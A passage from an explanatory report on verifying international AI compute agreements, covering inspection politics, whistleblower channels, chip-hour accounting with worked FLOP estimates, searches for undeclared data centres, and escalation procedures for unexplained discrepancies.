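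Legal rights to inspect also don't guarantee that governments will use them. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. Publicly accusing another state is politically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Routine visits avoid this problem because no state has to accuse another.

### Secrets on the same cluster

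Countries have also often failed to agree to inspections at all. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The article in War on the Rocks treats both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence instead of on-site inspections.

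The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for such failures. A state needs enough access to tell whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely grant, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer mutual restraint. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise and have one purpose, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

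War on the Rocks places AI clusters between these two cases. They are easy to recognise because they are large industrial sites with visible power supplies, but they may mix commercial, intelligence and military work. An inspector who checks the chip inventory, network and workload to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for military work.

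The article proposes a remedy it calls filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, the inspectors might receive only a weekly statement that no run exceeded the limit. The article admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Even a narrow answer can reveal something when combined with other information. Suppose the inspectors also receive the share of a site's chips used for training, and it falls from 60% to 10% in one week. A rival could guess that a large run has just ended and a new model is coming. Better analysis software would let the rival learn more from the same figures, including those it stored years earlier.

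Physical separation is simpler. The START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors didn't have to tell similar rockets apart. Governments could likewise move military and intelligence work to separate buildings and open the rest to inspection. This costs money and reduces flexibility, and it leaves open who would check the military buildings. The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. That seems unavoidable, but a government that wanted to cheat would know to put its forbidden run at one of those sites.

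*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. This would exempt many sites, but the largest clusters are also likely to hold the most valuable secrets, and an operator could avoid inspection by spreading a run over smaller ones.

The conflict is much less severe for a domestic regulator, because the main secrets are commercial and a court can punish an inspector who sells them. Between rival states, it may determine whether an audit takes place. War on the Rocks adds that a state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival any warning, however well the inspectors protect its secrets.

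### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that inspectors would not find in a server room. Baker and colleagues include interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. All three need little new technology, and each can provide evidence on every part of the audit, from false records to hidden clusters. Their reliability is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

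Interviews work best when inspectors can compare the answers with each other and with the records. The 40,000-chip run in the earlier example would have had about 2,200 restarts in 70 days. An engineer who was on call for it and a colleague interviewed separately should remember some of the same failures. If neither can describe any, the inspectors should question whether the run took place as declared. An operator can coach its staff to tell the same story but may not have prepared them for every question.

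The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could supervise. Supervision protects researchers from threats or recruitment by a foreign service, but they are very unlikely to admit to a secret government project with an official from their own government in the room. Researchers therefore need a separate, confidential way to report violations.

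Such a channel can achieve more when more people know about a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but they quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. If each of 150 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance of at least one report would be 78%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. With 150 people chosen by a government for their loyalty, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting, it would be 14%. Projects can also hide their purpose from most of the staff, and a technician who thinks the run is legal would have no reason to report it.

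Protecting whistleblowers can raise these odds. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not explicitly protect informants from retaliation by their own governments, so the MIRI draft would ban retaliation, void secrecy agreements that prevent reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about paying whistleblowers, since a government may see payment as bribing its citizens to betray it. Domestic regulators face less resistance to rewards, as the American bill on chip smuggling shows.

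An informant's report may be wrong, because the informant may have misunderstood a permitted job, hold a grudge, or work for a rival that wants an excuse to inspect a sensitive site. Auditors should therefore use a report mainly to decide where to look. If an engineer says that an undeclared cluster in a certain building trained a model in March, inspectors can visit the building, compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry, and ask for the March electricity bills. If they find 5,000 unregistered chips, they no longer need the engineer's word to show that the cluster exists, and they may not have to reveal that anyone came forward.

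## Accounting for every chip-hour and searching for undeclared clusters

Most audits start without a tip that leads inspectors to a particular building, so the auditor has to work from totals. In compute accounting, the auditor adds up the chip-hours an operator had, subtracts those its verified jobs used, and works out what the operator could have done with the rest. The total comes from the chip registry, and the job records show where the hours went. The auditor uses measurements, re-runs and inspections to judge how far to trust those records.

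Baker and colleagues find that chips are the most suitable of an AI developer's resources to account for. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have many other uses. AI chips are specialised, and large numbers of them are hard to overlook.

### One quarter on the 100,000-chip cluster

In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the auditor has verified the following uses.

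| Use | Chip-hours | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 67.2 million | 31% | Scheduler and training logs, re-run segments |
| Inference | 110 million | 51% | Bills, traffic records, re-run samples |
| Experiments | 25 million | 12% | Job records, checkpoints |
| Unexplained | 13.8 million | 6% | None |

The unexplained hours equal about 6,400 chips working all quarter. At 60% utilisation, they could hold

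13.8 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The account therefore rules out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on these chips, but not one of 10^25. To rule out the smaller run, the auditor must reduce the remainder to less than 4.6 million chip-hours, or 2.1% of the total. This may be possible if much of the remainder has an innocent explanation. For example, if power meters show that chips were switched off for 10 million of the 13.8 million hours, the other 3.8 million would be enough for only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

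Some of the hours may also have gone to non-AI work, such as weather simulation, which needs different checks. Baker and colleagues suggest the operator could move this work to ordinary processors, agree on a separate test for it, or open the records to the auditor if they aren't sensitive. They also recommend asking whether the claimed use makes sense for the company. A large AI developer claiming to have spent $1 billion on weather simulation would look suspicious. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would buy 500 million chip-hours, more than twice what this cluster provides in a quarter.

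### Why the auditor assumes high utilisation

If the auditor assumed 20% utilisation, the unexplained chip-hours would appear to allow only 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the auditor would wrongly rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. An operator with few hidden chip-hours has a strong reason to use them efficiently. Baker and colleagues give a utilisation range from below 1% to around 90% for different kinds of work. At 90%, the unexplained hours could allow 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves both conclusions unchanged.

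The same caution applies to the declared run, where it makes a bigger difference. Its log gives 67.2 million chip-hours at 39.7% utilisation. But the operator might have completed the run in fewer hours, used the rest for something else, and reported a slow job. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest crediting the operator only with the hours an efficient run would have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × highest plausible utilisation)

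| Highest plausible utilisation of the declared run | Chip-hours it explains | Unexplained in the whole account | Possible hidden work at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.7% (as logged) | 67.2 million | 13.8 million | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 53.3 million | 27.7 million | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 44.4 million | 36.6 million | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under the strictest assumption, an honest operator with a slow cluster couldn't account for 22.8 million of its chip-hours. To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues would use a rate that similar clusters have reached in practice, and would help the operator reach it, perhaps with compensation. The figure of 67.2 million also becomes much more credible if a re-run on the original cluster matches the logged time, even with the auditor's engineers looking for ways to speed it up.

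The same test applies to inference. If the operator could have served its customers in 10% fewer hours than it declared, another 11 million chip-hours were available for other work, enough for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Another method is to credit only the chip-hours in which the power draw and network traffic matched the pattern of a verified job. A faster version of the job would probably have a different pattern. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to finish the job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern, and nobody has yet tested how hard that is.

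### Repeated work, idle time and number formats

An auditor can also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw and compare it with what the declared jobs required. Repeated computation complicates this comparison. If the declared run recalculated every prediction step to save memory, its chips did 1.28 × 10^26 operations for a job that needed 9.6 × 10^25. The difference, 3.2 × 10^25, is slightly more than the chips could have done in all the unexplained chip-hours at 60% utilization. An operator could therefore claim to have repeated work when it had trained another model. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties cap the ratio of actual to necessary operations. Banning repetition altogether would make training considerably less efficient but would have little effect on inference, which normally involves none.

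Power readings can also be consistent with more than one set of jobs. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 units of each and hiding half the work. The auditor can prevent this by rejecting any division of jobs that an efficient operator wouldn't have chosen.

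A declared job can hide idle time, because the scheduler log counts pauses for restarts as part of the run. The example run would have had about 2,200 restarts. If each took ten minutes, as Salpekar and colleagues found on a larger cluster, the pauses would total 14.7 million chip-hours, more than the entire unexplained remainder. The auditor should check that power fell during the restarts, because waiting chips draw much less power than chips training something else.

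The number format also matters. At an H100's 8-bit speed, the 13.8 million unexplained hours could supply 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% of peak speed and 9.9 × 10^25 at full speed, just below 10^26. But the 36.6 million hours in the strictest row of the table could supply 1.6 × 10^26 at 60%, and the account would no longer rule out a 10^26 FLOP run. Ruling out a run of that size therefore depends on showing that the declared jobs needed their hours.

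### Adding up sites, owners and quarters

An operator can split a run among several sites, so the auditor also has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites. Four clusters with 13.8 million unexplained chip-hours each have 55.2 million in total, enough for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 60% utilization. One cluster with 13.8 million unexplained chip-hours in each of four successive quarters reaches the same total, and the operator can use them for a single run by saving a checkpoint in March and continuing in April. Unexplained hours should therefore carry over into the next account until the operator explains them.

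All the accounts have to use the same cut-off times. Otherwise an operator could move chips between sites and leave the same days out of both sites' accounts. For rented chips, the auditor also has to reconcile the provider's account with the customer's. If a cloud provider sold 20 million chip-hours to a customer that can explain only 18 million, the other 2 million could have supplied 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

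This addition can't go on indefinitely. The 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 provide about 35 billion chip-hours a quarter, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 46 million of them, or 0.13%. No realistic global account will be that exact. Auditors have to exclude combinations on other grounds, for example because two sites exchanged too little data to train one model. Secrecy also gets harder as the number of sites grows. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) considers a network of tens of thousands of small nodes that technicians would have to visit for setup and maintenance, and argues that a violator couldn't be sure that no technician would report it.

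### Clusters that nobody declared

Everything so far concerns chips the auditor knows about. Finding hidden chips is a separate task, as it is in the nuclear safeguards that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes.

A search for hidden clusters can start with chips that are unaccounted for, because a hidden cluster would need them. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's figures to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million. If those were all as powerful as H100s and in one place, they could do 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The count therefore limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but the limit is far too high to rule out a large undeclared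 training run.

Satellite images can help find the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, AI data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A series of images also shows when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check, because permits and company announcements aren't reliable enough alone.

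Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, permits or existing databases before examining images of it. This works for large commercial projects, whose owners often advertise them. The sites it has identified hold only 15% of the world's AI chips, partly because it has focused on the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 83,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 23 days. Epoch AI also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it, or how much.

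### Where power and cooling stop helping

An intelligence agency could search all the images of a country instead of waiting for a news report. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and the paper notes that its 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis. But the building equipment is a physical reason to expect a threshold of about that size.

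| H100s | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What it could be confused with | Time for 10^25 FLOP at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10–12 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of similar size | 19 days |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | Large chillers, perhaps no towers | Other medium-sized data centres, factories | 39 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 6 months |
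| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A very large number of commercial buildings | 5 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building this small is unusual. Below 5 to 10 megawatts, towers are uneconomical, and the site starts to look like many others. A cluster of 5,000 H100s is close to this limit.

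Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. A data centre draws nearly constant power, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, the largest of which could draw 500 megawatts. A new 6-megawatt load on an empty field would stand out in a utility's records, but in a data centre that already draws 120 megawatts it would raise the total by 5%, as a new customer or a hot month might. An auditor needs the utility's cooperation to see these records, and a state hiding a cluster could falsify them or generate its own electricity.

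All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that auditors can't rule out actively concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although clusters near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Construction, suppliers and intelligence

Hiding a finished building is easier than hiding its construction. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* lists public records that could reveal a new site, including building permits, requests for grid connections, water use and job advertisements. Auditors can also ask the companies that make transformers, chillers and network switches where their products went. One unusual purchase is weak evidence, but a warehouse company that bought network switches, leased a site near a substation and advertised for data-centre technicians would be worth a visit.

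Underwater data centres are an extreme test of this approach. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s under the sea would need about 150 megawatts. Thermal satellites would probably not detect the heat once the cluster was running in open water. But the operator would need shipyards that can build pressure vessels and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, most of which broadcast their position. Large training runs also need constant repairs, so service vessels would keep returning. Teague and colleagues therefore expect detection mainly during construction and maintenance. They think a violator would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the chips more easily and deliveries attract less attention.

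Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and break into networks. These methods don't need the suspected state's consent and could reveal sites with no visible cooling. But other countries can't easily check the findings, as Baker and colleagues point out, and a government may refuse to reveal how it learned of a site. Like a whistleblower's report, the information is then most useful for choosing where to inspect.

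How soon a search succeeds matters as much as whether it does. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for warning that is reliable, with a very high chance of detection, and early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates what size of site a search can find, but not how long the search takes. Searching during construction makes early detection much more likely. Suppose a search has a 5% chance each month of noticing a large site. Over 18 months of construction, the chance of finding the site before it opens is 60%. If the search starts only when a site with 100,000 chips opens, the violator can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days, and the chance of finding the site before then is about 3%.

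A smaller site is harder to detect but has to stay hidden for longer. With 5,000 H100s, the same run takes nearly 13 months. If the monthly chance of detection is 1%, the search has a 12% chance of finding the site during the run. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that the search should start well before an agreement's limits take effect, while any secret sites are still under construction.

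### Confirmed, unexplained or contradicted

At the end of an audit, the auditor should give a separate finding for each claim. A claim is confirmed if the evidence leaves no realistic way for it to be false, and contradicted if reliable evidence is incompatible with it. Otherwise it is unexplained, meaning that the operator may have complied but the auditor can't show it.

| Claim for the quarter | Evidence | Finding |
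|---|---|---|
| No hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on the registered chips | Timed re-runs support the declared hours, and the remainder is too small | Confirmed |
| No hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on the registered chips | The remainder could hold 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Unexplained |
| A hall of 40,000 chips was idle for three weeks | The auditor's meter recorded 50 MW | Contradicted |
| The operator has no undeclared cluster | The search found none, but 5,000 registered chips are missing | Unexplained |

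A contradicted claim shows that the declaration was false, but it isn't necessarily a violation. The hall may have been running permitted inference that someone forgot to log, so the auditor still has to establish what the chips did.

The auditor should also state the assumptions behind a confirmed claim, such as the highest utilisation considered and the smallest hidden site the search could have found. Otherwise, readers may take "we found no undeclared cluster" to mean that none exists.

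Unexplained findings will be common. For example, Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling* cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. The missing chips could be in storage, at another site or in China. An auditor who had only the import and data-centre counts would have to record the difference as unexplained and ask for the serial numbers.

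### Telling error from cheating

Most alarms will probably be false, because most operators comply most of the time. Suppose auditors close 640 accounts a year, one per quarter for each of 160 large sites, and two of them conceal a violation. The audit has an 80% chance of flagging each of those two, and it wrongly flags 5% of the honest accounts. The auditors then get about 34 alarms a year, of which one or two are real. A second, independent check of the flagged accounts, with the same error rates, would leave about three alarms, nearly half of them real.

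Cankaya warns that if auditors treat every technical fault as deliberate, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but that if operators know they can blame any anomaly on a malfunction, they have less reason to fear detection. Cankaya proposes first testing the verification system before it goes into service, to learn which false alarms it typically produces and why. For example, if auditors know that a certain meter fails about once a month in a recognisable way, one such failure will alarm them less, and six in a month will make them more suspicious.

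The pattern of discrepancies can also help auditors distinguish honest mistakes from concealment. Honest mistakes should sometimes make an operator look worse and sometimes better. If twelve independent mistakes are each equally likely to overstate or understate the operator's compute, the chance that all twelve understate it is 1 in 4,096. But a badly calibrated meter could produce the same pattern, so the auditor should replace the meter and see whether the discrepancies stop. Lost records are more suspicious if they cover exactly the days when power use was unusually high.

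### Agreed steps of escalation

The parties should decide how to handle anomalies before one occurs. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses, which would apply to the example cluster as follows.

1. Ask for clarification. The operator gets a few days to explain the 13.8 million chip-hours, for example with repair records. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts from both sides have dealt with such questions.
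2. Investigate the suspicious part more closely. The auditor re-runs more samples, visits the halls concerned and interviews their staff. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an ambiguous result by measuring a plant's whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive.
3. Ask for more intrusive access. Tests that normally report only whether a job complied could release more detail, and people could read records that normally only software examines.
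4. Pause the chips. In an extreme case, the operator switches off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continues.
5. Apply part of the penalty. This deters an operator from assembling a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

The steps need deadlines, because at 60% utilisation the whole cluster could do 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. If clarification takes two weeks and a closer investigation another month, the run may be over before the auditor can ask for a pause. A partial pause would be easier to accept early on. Switching off 6,400 chips, the equivalent of the unexplained hours, would cost about $300,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $4.8 million for the whole cluster. But a partial pause only helps if the auditor knows which chips are suspicious.

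Cankaya wants the procedure to end reliably in a decision that the cause was either technical error or malice, but does not say how to design one that both sides would accept. No procedure will settle some cases, because the relevant logs are gone and the engineers remember nothing. An agreement can partly avoid the question of intent by making it a breach in itself to leave more than a set share of chip-hours unexplained. The auditor then has to prove only that the gap exists. Careless operators would sometimes be penalized for honest mistakes, so the penalty for a first gap should be much smaller than for a proven hidden run, and should rise if the gaps continue.
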